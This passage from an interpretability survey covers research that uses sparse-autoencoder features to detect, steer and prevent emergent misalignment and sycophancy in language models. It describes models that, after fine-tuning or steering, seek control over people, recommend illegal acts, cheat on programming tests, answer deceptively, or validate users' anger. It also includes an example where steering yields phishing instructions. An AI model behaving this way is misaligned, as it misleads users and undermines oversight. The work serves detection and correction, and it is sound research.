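The averages cover all tokens of the 44 test conversations except the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Wang and colleagues averaged $\Delta_i$ over nine misaligned models, eight fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. They numbered the features by rank, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest rise, and kept the top 1,000, about 0.05% of the dictionary.

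The second step tests whether those features affect behaviour. The team steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features at the same strength, 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they tried 15 strengths and used the highest one that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. They then kept the ten features with the strongest effect. Even with one answer per question, the two rounds would need about 70,000 graded answers.

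| Rank by rise in activity | Label | Some of the tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | killing, attackers, executions |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | fake, pretend, Galileo |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | magically, idiot, hollywood |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | align, preferably, mission |
| 249 | Understatement | casually, harmless, ordinary |
| 269 | Scathing review | miserable, pathetic, dreadful |
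| 274 | Conflict in fiction | punish, creepy, sinister |
| 340 | "What not to do" | misuse, dishonest, underestimate |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | liberated, rescued, unlike |
| 573 | First-person narrative | relish, joy, embrace |

The ranks show how much the steering test mattered. Only one of these features was among the ten largest rises, and four were among the top 100. A search by label would also have missed some, since first-person narrative is not an obvious source of malicious answers.

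### The toxic persona

Feature #10 had the largest effect on misalignment. In web text it is most active on quotations from morally dubious people, including a Nazi war criminal and a fictional villain. In chats it is most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play an unrestrained character. Its peak activity distinguished these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. Wang and colleagues therefore think the feature represents a type of character rather than a single trait, and call it the "toxic persona".

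Turning the feature up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. When a user offered to grant it one wish, the steered model asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. According to OpenAI, turning the feature down almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model fine-tuned on insecure code, but not in the one fine-tuned on bad legal advice. Some other feature, or something the SAE does not capture, probably contributed to the legal model's misalignment. OpenAI describes this kind of steering as a "blunt instrument". At strengths high enough to cause misalignment, the text was sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly.

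The features also differ in the misbehaviour they cause. Turning up the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas turning up the sarcasm and satire feature did cause factual errors. The best feature to steer therefore depends on which kind of bad answer the correction is meant to prevent.

To see why training on bad car advice would turn up a feature for villains, Wang and colleagues steered the original model towards the toxic persona and measured how well it predicted the fine-tuning examples. Its predictions improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Turning up the persona is therefore one way for the model to fit the bad examples, but it also affects answers on other subjects. The team found a similar pattern in o3-mini, a reasoning model they rewarded for wrong answers, which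 sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

### Recognising a misaligned model

Among the models fine-tuned on synthetic advice and code, the rise in the toxic persona feature's activity separated misaligned from aligned models without error. For the best features, activity on a single test question could accurately classify a model. The result is partly circular, because the team had used some of the same misaligned models to find the feature. But the ranking had not used the models fine-tuned on good advice, so it did not guarantee that the feature's activity would stay low in them.

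The feature can also give early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared in the team's tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

Another experiment shows why a feature that helps detect misalignment may be the wrong one to steer. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating in programming tests. The model had a misalignment score of zero, but it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have. The toxic persona feature was more active in this model than in one trained without cheating, yet turning it up in the original GPT-4o did not increase this kind of deception. When the team repeated the comparison using tests for deception and related behaviours, they found a feature that is active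 when one character lies to another, and turning it up did increase the deception.

### Features that became less active

Fine-tuning on bad advice also suppresses some features. For *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), OpenAI researchers took the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most and turned each one up in the misaligned models. Many of the ten that best restored good behaviour relate to answering questions or giving advice.

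The best of these features, #-1, was also the one whose activity had fallen most. Turning it up reduced misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models, whereas the other features that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent. No other feature in the dictionary is as active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages, so OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature.

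The ranking was less helpful for the other nine features, which ranged from #-66 to #-950. Two of them ranked below 850th, so a longer shortlist might well have contained more such features.

Many of these features had little effect when the researchers turned them down in the original model. Turning up the toxic persona feature causes misalignment, and turning it down reduces misalignment. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that cause misalignment from features that protect against it. A search that tested only whether features could cause misalignment would have missed many of the protective features, including some of the most useful for correction.

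Turning up the assistant persona feature may have side effects that the tests of misalignment and coherence could not detect. An LLM described the answers as clear, neutral and practical with the feature turned up, and as creative and whimsical with it turned down. A correction that makes every answer sound like practical advice could make the model worse at writing fiction.

### The same search in open-weight models

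Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, carried out a similar search in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They averaged the activations on the last token before the answer and took the difference between the two models. They then ranked features by how closely their directions matched that difference:

$$s_i=\cos\!\left(\bar h_{\text{after}}-\bar h_{\text{before}},\;d_i\right).$$

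They picked ten features per model by hand from the top 200 of 131,072, using labels and a quick steering test. The test measured the probability of the bad option in 32 two-option questions, such as whether to keep or return a lost wallet, so the model did not have to write anything. The selected features included an evil persona, psychological manipulation and sarcasm. None had a cosine above 0.141 with the change, so each direction alone accounts for at most 2% of the change's squared length. Fine-tuning had evidently changed much more than these features.

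Arditi and Chen then set all ten features to zero, which Wang and colleagues had not done. This ablation is better evidence than subtraction that the features contributed to the misbehaviour. The rate of misaligned answers fell considerably in both models but did not reach zero. In Llama, the ten features had also become more active after fine-tuning on good data, though by less, so part of a rise in activity can come from fine-tuning in general.

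To remove changes that come from the field itself, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* compares each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. For each field, the researchers took the 200 features whose activity rose most and the 200 whose activity fell most. Most of these features had no apparent connection with alignment, and many tracked the structure of the conversation. The researchers used labels to choose 25 to 39 candidates per model, then increased the activity of those features in the well-behaved models.

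| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate from one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% |

Only 20% of the candidates caused misalignment, and a feature's rank by activity did not correlate with its effect. The labels did help, since the chosen features in Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen produced average misalignment rates of 4.6%, 2.2% and 3.3%, while random features from the same shortlists produced 0.2% or less. The researchers tested the most promising features at extra strengths, which somewhat favoured the chosen ones but is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

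Steering with Gemma 3's most effective feature, a jailbreak persona, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Steering probably pushed the feature well beyond the level it reaches in a misaligned model.

How much misalignment a feature caused did not predict how well it could correct misalignment. In Qwen and Gemma 2, turning down the feature that had caused the most misalignment failed to correct the models fine-tuned on different fields. Steering a different Gemma 2 feature, for megalomaniacal declarations, reduced misalignment to about 1%. Turning suppressed features back up also worked, as it had in GPT-4o. In the medical Llama model, turning up a feature for statements about the assistant's role reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. A feature chosen for correction therefore needs to be tested on the misaligned model itself.

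### Blocking features during fine-tuning

The comparison can also help prevent the problem. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, chose 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B and then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for moving them in the harmful direction:

$$L=L_{\text{fine-tuning}}+\lambda\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,a_k-a_k^{\text{orig}})^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,a_k^{\text{orig}}-a_k)^2\Big].$$

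$K^+$ contains the chosen features that had become more active in the misaligned model, and $K^-$ contains those that had become less active. $a_k^{\text{orig}}$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the original model on the same text. The penalty is averaged over the answer tokens. If a feature in $K^+$ has an activity of 2 in the original model, it adds 0 to the penalty when its activity is 1.5, and 1 when its activity is 3.

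Ustaomeroglu and Qu started with the 250 features whose activity rose most and the 250 whose activity fell most. They then steered with each feature to see whether it could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. To check whether this test was necessary, they also blocked the 20 features whose activity changed most. This reduced misalignment only partly, and much less than blocking the features that passed the test. Blocking 20 random features had no effect.

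They blocked features found using financial advice while fine-tuning models on six other kinds of bad data, including health advice and insecure code. On average, this reduced misalignment by 93% and raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned the narrow task of giving bad answers almost as well as they did without blocking.

Blocking more features generally helped, with a sharp improvement at about 13. But the three features added between 10 and 13 had little effect on their own, so the improvement came from the size of the set rather than from one crucial feature. Blocking only the features whose activity had risen, or only those whose activity had fallen, worked less well than blocking both.

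Misalignment returned when fine-tuning continued. One model reached about 32% misalignment after two passes through the data, although the blocked features had barely changed. A new search in the same layer found other features that could cause and reduce misalignment, with an average effect about 0.6 times that of the original 20. Blocking a larger set of 100, including features from the new search, kept misalignment lower. The model therefore relied mainly on the first 20 features to produce the behaviour in a short training run, but it could learn to produce it in other ways.

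### Correcting the model with good examples

Further fine-tuning is a simpler way to correct emergent misalignment, and it requires no choice of features. Wang and colleagues used secure code to fine-tune the model they had previously fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. OpenAI reports that misalignment fell to 0% after 30 training steps, or 120 examples. The full study reports 0.1% after 35 steps and attributes the remainder to one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% after 35 steps.

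Retraining on good health advice made the toxic persona less active but did not return it to its original level. The model also still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The retraining may have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without removing what the model had learned from the insecure code.

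A developer who only wants to repair such a model would probably do better to start with good examples, if they are available, than with a search through two million features. The search has other uses, such as explaining why the model changed and detecting problems that the usual tests miss. Wang and colleagues warn that light retraining may not work for other kinds of misalignment.

### What the comparison can miss

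Ranking features by their average change in activity can place a feature that has no effect on the behaviour above one that does. Suppose fine-tuning raises feature A by 0.1 on all 200 tokens of a conversation, and feature B by 5 on only the token where the model selects a harmful plan. The average rise is 0.1 for A and 0.025 for B, so A ranks higher even if only B affects the answer. A feature can also matter without its activity changing at all, if fine-tuning alters how later layers respond to it. Steering with the shortlisted features can rule out those that have no effect, but it cannot identify important features that the ranking left out.

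Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who both worked on the original study, acknowledge this weakness. When they compared the top 100 features by change in activity with the top 100 by attribution, the attribution list contained more features that could cause or reduce misalignment. They expect ranking by change in activity to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, because when a model learns many things, the activity of many features will change greatly for reasons unrelated to the misbehaviour.

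Emergent misalignment was also a favourable case because Wang and colleagues already knew what the misbehaviour was, had questions that reliably produced it, and could detect it with an LLM judge. They also tried ranking features on the fine-tuning examples instead of the test questions. The toxic persona and the three sarcasm features in the table still ranked among the top 100, but two of the ten dropped out of the top 1,000. Even with this ranking, the steering step would have required a test for the misbehaviour.

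The method also requires two closely related models, one that misbehaves and one that does not. The team had both because they had caused the misbehaviour themselves with a short round of fine-tuning. A developer whose model began misbehaving at some point during months of training may have no well-behaved version similar enough to compare.

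## Unwanted agreement with users: features chosen by attribution

A developer without a well-behaved model for comparison can compare good and bad answers from a single model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do this with attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an answer. They tested the method on a model with emergent misalignment and on one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

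Sycophancy is excessive agreement with users, and it can do more harm than ordinary flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. As with deception, no fixed list of words can identify this behaviour.

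### Estimating an ablation without running it

Attribution starts from mean ablation. Suppose a model gives an unwanted answer $C$ to a prompt. Let $h$ be the activation at one token of the prompt, $\bar h$ the average activation over a large set of prompts, and $d$ a feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. The projection $h\cdot d$ measures how far the activation extends along the feature's direction. Mean ablation returns this projection to its usual value, $\bar h\cdot d$:

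$$h' = h-\big((h-\bar h)\cdot d\big)\,d .$$

The model's loss on the answer is $L=-\log p(C)$. If the feature helped produce the answer, ablating it makes the answer less likely, so the loss rises. Measuring that rise exactly would take a separate run for every feature. Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimate it with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line near $h$:

$$L(h')\approx L(h)+g\cdot(h'-h), \qquad g=\nabla_h L .$$

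Substituting the formula for $h'$ gives the attribution $\delta$:

$$L(h')-L(h)\;\approx\;\delta=-(g\cdot d)\,\big((h-\bar h)\cdot d\big).$$

One forward and one backward pass provide $h$ and $g$ for every token. Each feature then needs only two dot products per token, which is manageable even for a dictionary of 2 million features. The researchers then average $\delta$ over the tokens of the prompt.

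The first factor, $g\cdot d$, is the gradient along the feature's direction. It is negative if turning the feature up would make the answer more likely. The second factor is the feature's deviation from its usual level. A feature gets a high attribution if it makes the answer more likely and is unusually active.

The product is also positive when both signs are reversed. Suppose a protective feature is 3 units below its average and has a gradient of +0.2, so turning it up would make the bad answer less likely. Its attribution is $-(0.2)(-3)=0.6$, which correctly indicates that its low level contributed to the answer. But correcting the model would mean turning this feature up instead of down, so someone choosing features would need to check the sign of the deviation as well as the score. Zero ablation, which Marks and colleagues used for SHIFT, would give the feature a score of 0 if it were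 completely inactive.

The derivation simplifies by using the projection $h\cdot d$ instead of the activation that the SAE's encoder would compute, and the two can differ when features overlap. Suppose a feature is inactive, but its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with that of another feature, which is active at strength 10. The inactive feature's projection is then 3, so it can get a high score because of the other feature.

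### Activity, gradient and attribution

An invented example shows how the possible rankings differ. A user plans to spend their savings on a system for predicting lottery numbers, and the model encourages them. Three features have these values:

| Feature | Gradient | Deviation from average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: money | −0.02 | 10 | 0.20 |
| B: flattery | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C: enthusiasm | −0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |

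Ranking by activity puts A first, because the prompt is about money. Ranking by gradient puts B first, because a small increase in B would raise the answer's probability the most. But B is already at its usual level, so returning it to that level would change nothing. Ranking by attribution puts C first. Its score of 1.00 is a prediction that ablating it would multiply the answer's probability by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

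Experiments on question answering show that attribution can be much better than activity at finding features that matter to an answer. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-9B questions about short passages and kept the questions it answered correctly. They removed the top-ranked features and measured how often the answer still matched exactly. Their version of attribution multiplies the gradient by the feature's activity, which corresponds to zero ablation.

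| Features removed | Still correct, chosen by activity | Still correct, chosen by attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

Using the same features to produce a different answer was much harder. Shu and colleagues replaced the top ten features for one question with those for another question about the same passage. The model then gave the other question's answer 8.0% of the time when they chose the features by attribution, and 4.6% when they chose them by activity.

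The gradient is more relevant than attribution for steering, at least at low strengths. Steering adds the same amount of a direction whatever the feature's current level, so the deviation does not affect the result. In the lottery example, subtracting 4 units of B would raise the loss on the bad answer by about 1.20, compared with 1.00 for C. B would therefore be slightly better for suppressing the answer, even though it played no part in producing it.

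Dupre la Tour and Mossing draw a similar distinction. They recommend the gradient for finding features that could produce an answer, and attribution for finding those that did. They also recommend calculating attribution on answers the model wrote itself, since it makes little sense to look inside the model for the cause of an answer that came from somewhere else.

Guo and colleagues tested how well the gradient predicts the effect of steering a feature at a strength equal to its maximum activity. In 28 comparisons across four models, the gradient identified the candidate with the largest effect 16 times, compared with three times for a statistical ranking and once for a linear probe. But at five times the maximum activity, the actual effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features.

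### Subtracting the good answer

A feature can have a high attribution without contributing to what was wrong with an answer, because features for the conversation's language, topic or format can make every reasonable answer more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore collect a second answer to the same prompt, one without the unwanted behaviour, and subtract each feature's attribution for that answer from its attribution for the first.

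In the lottery example, a good answer would warn the user about the risk. Suppose A's gradient on this answer is again −0.02. Its attribution is then 0.20 on both answers and the difference is 0, because mentioning money is equally relevant to encouragement and to a warning. C's gradient on the good answer is +0.05, which gives it an attribution of −0.20. Its difference is

$$1.00-(-0.20)=1.20 .$$

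B still has a deviation of 0, so its difference is 0 whatever its gradient.

The activations on the prompt are the same for both answers, because the model processes the prompt before it writes anything. Only the gradients differ, so the score simplifies to

$$\delta_{\text{bad}}-\delta_{\text{good}}=-\big((g_{\text{bad}}-g_{\text{good}})\cdot d\big)\big((h-\bar h)\cdot d\big).$$

This estimates how far ablating the feature would reduce $\log p(\text{bad})-\log p(\text{good})$. For C, the difference is 1.20, so the odds of the bad answer against the good one would be expected to fall to about 30% of their original value.

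A single pair of answers can differ in many irrelevant ways, such as length or the example they open with. Averaging over many pairs reduces the influence of these differences, but only if they vary from pair to pair. If the bad answers are consistently longer or more emotional, features for length or emotion will still rank highly.

Averaging over the prompt's tokens also misses features that become active only after the model has started its answer. The method is therefore better suited to misbehaviour that is already likely by the end of the prompt than to misbehaviour that emerges partway through the answer.

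### Misalignment and undesirable validation

For the first experiment, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs from prompts that sometimes led to aligned answers and sometimes to misaligned ones. For the second, they used a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs in an undesirable way, and collected 148 pairs. In each experiment they kept the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution.

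Many of the top features for misalignment were obviously related to it. The logit lens associated the highest-ranked feature with "outrage", the second with "murdering" and the fourth with "fraudulent". Others in the top 15 promoted "hypocrisy", "hacker" and "immoral". The ranking had not used these words, so they provide some independent support for it.

The researchers then steered with each feature on its own. They turned it down in the misbehaving model to see whether the behaviour became rarer, and turned it up in a well-behaved model to see whether the behaviour appeared. GPT-5 graded the new answers. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models.

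As with misalignment, the attribution list contained more effective features for undesirable validation, and its features had a larger average effect in both experiments. The well-behaved model provides the stronger test because the attribution scores came entirely from the misbehaving model. Features that contributed to the behaviour in one model could therefore produce it in another.

However, attribution used pairs of answers already sorted into good and bad, while the activity ranking used the difference between two models. Part of attribution's advantage may therefore come from the sorted answers rather than the gradient. Ranking features by their activity in those same answers would help test this. The comparison would have to use the answer tokens, since activity on the prompt is identical for both answers.

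### The provocative feature

The same feature ranked first by attribution in both experiments, and it was the strongest at causing both behaviours among all the features tested from either ranking. Turning it up in the well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not say whether these are percentage points or relative increases. Percentage points seem more likely for misalignment, because the model they steered had shown no misaligned behaviour before steering.

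The feature promotes tokens such as "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable", "revolt" and "evil". In web text, it is most active on long political arguments, including emotional commentary on government and ideology. GPT-5 described the answers steered with it as provocative and incendiary, often with violent or extreme rhetoric. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature. Its typical texts are quite different from those of the toxic persona feature.

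One possible explanation is that the model treats misalignment and undesirable validation as the same kind of behaviour. The attribution results support some connection between the two, because they come from answers the models gave without steering. The behaviours can also overlap. A model that agrees with an angry user may adopt the user's anger, and OpenAI described the GPT-4o update as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

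The feature's direction may also be so extreme that pushing along it disrupts many kinds of behaviour. A well-behaved model rarely shows either problem, so almost any serious disruption could only worsen its scores. The feature's effect on both behaviours would then be weak evidence of how the model represents them.

Random controls make the simplest form of this explanation less likely. Many of the features chosen by attribution had effects outside the typical range for random features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, random features almost never caused coherent misalignment, and the three strongest Gemma 2 features produced different kinds of misalignment on the same prompt. One made the model demand worship, another made it prescribe moral roles for men and women, and the third made it call for mass mobilisation. General disruption would not explain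 these differences.

Sycophancy may be more sensitive to disruption in some models. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, gave Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B philosophical questions in which the user stated an opinion. They measured the model's preference for the answer that matched it:

$$s=\log p(\text{agreeing answer})-\log p(\text{other answer}).$$

At the strength used in the main tests, steering along ten random directions changed $s$ by an average of −0.15 on Gemma and −0.76 on Qwen, where the effect varied greatly from one direction to another. The best directions still had larger effects than the random average, but on Qwen they were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond it. Some of the apparent success of steering on Qwen may therefore have come from disturbing the model.

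The random directions made Qwen agree less, whereas the provocative feature made OpenAI's model validate users more. This difference is not strong evidence that the provocative feature has a specific effect. Qwen agreed with the user 84% of the time before steering, so a disturbance that made its choices more random would reduce agreement. The same kind of disturbance could increase inappropriate validation in a model that rarely shows it.

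Kelkar and colleagues also steered with directions for three roles, a sceptic, a devil's advocate and a judge, which other researchers had extracted without any data on sycophancy. On average, these directions achieved 68% of the reduction in $s$ that a purpose-built sycophancy direction did on Gemma, and 98% on Qwen. Yet they were almost perpendicular to that direction, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. Several different directions can therefore change the same behaviour, and a direction that affects sycophancy may not be how the model represents it.

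A third explanation, that the bad answers in both experiments share a dramatic tone, fits the results at least as well as the other two. A feature for that tone would make those answers more likely than their calmer alternatives, and would rank highly in both experiments. Turning it up would cause misalignment when the prompt invites extreme opinions, and validation when the prompt invites sympathy. The words the feature promotes and the texts that activate it support this explanation, which does not require the model to treat the two as the same kind of behaviour.

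One could test this by separating tone from agreement. If the feature represents tone, it should be active before justified but angry disagreement and inactive before calm agreement with a false belief. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes a related check on whether its sycophancy features only reflected politeness, positivity or length. The researchers compared the features' activity with seven characteristics of sycophancy, including flattery, conformity to the user's beliefs and failure to correct false assumptions, and used random features as a control.

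### When the straight line is a poor fit

Attribution relies on the gradient staying roughly constant as the feature moves from its current level to its average. This often fails when the model's response has levelled off. Suppose one feature determines the probability of a bad answer through an S-shaped curve:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},\qquad L=-\log p ,$$

where $u$ is the feature's projection, currently 4, and its average is 0. At 4, the bad answer has a probability of 98%. Ablating the feature would reduce this to 50% and raise the loss by 0.675. But the gradient at 4 is only −0.018, so the attribution is 0.072, about a ninth of the true effect. The feature is almost entirely responsible for the model's confidence, yet it gets a low score because adding slightly more or less of it would change little.

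Redundant features cause a similar problem. When either of two features is enough to produce the behaviour, the gradient may be close to zero for both, so neither reaches the shortlist.

Integrated gradients address saturation by averaging the gradient along the path from the ablated activation to the original one:

$$\delta_{\text{IG}}=-\big((h-\bar h)\cdot d\big)\int_0^1 g\big(h'+t(h-h')\big)\cdot d\;dt .$$

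For a single feature, this integral gives the exact effect of the ablation. In practice, researchers approximate it by calculating the gradient at a few points. In the example, the gradients at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 give an estimate of 0.665, close to the true value of 0.675.

Each point along the path requires an extra forward and backward pass. Following a separate path for each of 2 million features would require millions of passes, which gradients are meant to avoid. Moving all the features together from their averages to their current values requires only one set of passes. However, the estimate for each feature then depends on the values of the others along the path, so it no longer equals the effect of ablating that feature alone.

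Layer-wise relevance propagation also uses a single backward pass, but modifies the calculation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants during this pass. For an activation function such as GELU, it replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. At an input of −0.75, GELU has an output of about −0.17 but a slope close to zero. An ordinary gradient would therefore give the input almost no weight, although setting it to zero would remove the output completely. The ratio, 0.23, reflects that effect.

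Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested ordinary attribution and relevance propagation on sentences in which one person gives another an object and the model must name the recipient. They compared each method's estimates with the measured effects of replacing parts of the model's activity with activity from a sentence where the two people had swapped roles. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the estimates from ordinary attribution correlated with the measured effects at 0.006, and those from relevance propagation at 0.956. On a grammar task in Pythia-70M, relevance propagation found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

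Attribution can also overestimate effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated and measured effects for connections between parts of a model. On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects, and they explained only 27% of the variation in those effects.

Neither of these studies tested how well attribution ranks SAE features for steering, so the errors may differ in size for that task. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used ordinary attribution and acknowledged that the approximation could be poor. Their prompts may have made it more accurate, because a model that gives both good and bad answers to a prompt is not fully certain of either. The steering test removes features whose effects attribution overestimated, so underestimates are the more serious errors.

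### Side effects and combinations

Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with one feature at a time, so their experiments do not show whether several of the top features would work better together or duplicate one another's effects.

They report no test of side effects either. A feature active in political arguments may be useful when a user asks for a speech or a summary of a debate, and turning it down could make those answers bland. For sycophancy, a test should also check whether the corrected model still agrees with users who are right. Kelkar and colleagues checked this by giving Qwen eight true and eight false claims. With the sceptic or judge direction added, Qwen gave the correct fact in all 16 cases, as it had without steering. The test was small, and they did not measure general ability.

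Testing every shortlisted feature for side effects would add a lot of work, so it would help to predict them. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* measured how stable steering was and how widely its unintended effects spread, then predicted both from statistics available before steering. The predictions worked well for GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B but only weakly for Gemma-2-2B. The most informative statistics also differed between models and dictionaries, so a rule learned on one might not apply to another. A developer could still use such predictions alongside attribution to choose between features that contribute about equally to the misbehaviour.

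### Learning features from the activations that matter most

Attribution can only rank the features that an SAE has already learned, and most SAEs learn from a single layer that researchers choose in advance. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, instead use attribution to decide which layer the SAE should learn from at each token. For each layer $l$, they calculate

$$s_l=\nabla_{h_l}\log p(\text{next token})\cdot h_l .$$

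This score is a first-order estimate of how much the next token's log-probability would fall if the layer's whole activation were set to zero. It resembles feature attribution, except that it covers the whole activation instead of one direction and uses zero instead of the average as the baseline. For each token, they select the layer with the highest score, and they train one SAE on the selected activations. Their main experiments used layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B and a dictionary of 16,384 features.

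The gradient-based score works well for choosing layers even though it does not accurately estimate the effect of ablation. When Zeng and colleagues set each layer's activation to zero, layer 3 had the largest effect for every token, because removing an early activation disrupts everything after it. An SAE trained with layers chosen this way performed much like an ordinary one. Choosing layers by the gradient-based score selected all nine layers across tokens and led to an SAE with more interpretable features.

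To test steering, the team used HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired answers in which people preferred one to the other. They had used attribution to learn the dictionary, but they chose the features to steer by activity, looking for those more active in the preferred answers ("helpful" features) or in the rejected ones ("harmful" features). GPT-4o then compared steered and unsteered answers. The table shows how often it preferred the steered answer, next to the result expected if the features had the intended effect. TopK is an ordinary SAE trained on one layer, and RouteSAE learns to choose layers by how well it can reconstruct them.

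| Change | Expected | ScopeSAE | RouteSAE | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful feature up | above 50% | 62.5% | 46.0% | 26.0% |
| Helpful feature down | below 50% | 35.0% | 50.0% | 34.0% |
| Harmful feature up | below 50% | 35.7% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Harmful feature down | above 50% | 62.9% | 50.0% | 40.0% |

ScopeSAE was the only one of the five SAEs tested to give the expected result in all four rows. In one example, the unsteered model refused to explain how to obtain someone's bank details without their knowledge. With a helpful feature turned down, it described phishing and other methods. Turning the same feature up made the model interpret a question about becoming the "number one thug" as one about succeeding as an artist.

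The comparison between SAEs is less convincing. Zeng and colleagues report using 50 prompts for each feature and direction, so a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Fifty comparisons can only produce even percentages, so the ScopeSAE results must combine a different number of comparisons than the results for a single feature. The choice of strength may also have favoured ScopeSAE. When the team doubled the strength from 10 to 20, ScopeSAE's win rates fell to 17.5%, 2.5%, 7.1% and 18.6%, in the order of the table, as many answers became incoherent. If a strength of 10 was already too high for some of the other SAEs, their low win rates would reflect damaged answers rather than badly chosen features.

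Even at the lower strength, steering with ScopeSAE had substantial side effects. The model's most likely next token changed at about 28% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 34% to 39%. Any correction that alters an answer must change some tokens, but the rise in perplexity suggests that the steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

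## "As an AI" disclaimers: what changes with strength and in combination

Most of the searches described so far ended by steering one feature at a time to test it, often at a single strength. A feature that passes may still have a different effect at another strength, or when other features change with it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined both possibilities in small chat models that answer personal questions with stock phrases. For example, Gemma-2-2B answers a question about what fascinates it by explaining that a large language model does not experience fascination as humans do.

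The researchers ran most of their tests on Qwen3-1.7B and repeated the main ones on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To find candidate features, they gave Qwen twenty open questions and twenty practical tasks, such as writing a recipe, and collected 100 answers to each. Over 80% of the answers to the open questions used words from a small philosophical vocabulary, including "consciousness" and "existence". They ranked features by how much more active each was in these answers than in the rest.

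### The steering grid

A steering grid has one column for each strength and one row for each kind of intervention: a single feature, several features together, and a random direction. For the feature rows, the researchers scale each decoder direction to length 1, add the directions if there are several, and multiply the result by the steering strength. For the last row, they use a random direction of length 1.

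Each row shows whether a feature's effect changes in kind as the strength increases. Comparing the first two rows shows whether features behave differently in combination. The random row shows how much of an effect comes from how far the activation is pushed rather than the direction, provided that all the pushes are equally long.

### One feature at five strengths

One of Qwen's features was labelled "AI self-disclaimer", based on the answers in which it was most active. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with it while asking the model eight questions about its identity, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 96 answers at each steering strength.

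| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers flagged as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Variety of words, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Answers with intact text | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

The label implies that turning the feature down should produce fewer disclaimers and turning it up should produce more, but disclaimers fell slightly at −500 and also fell when the feature was turned up. Testing only at −500 would have seemed to confirm the label. At +500, the model often replaced the disclaimers with a contemplative voice. When asked whether it was sentient, it described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection".

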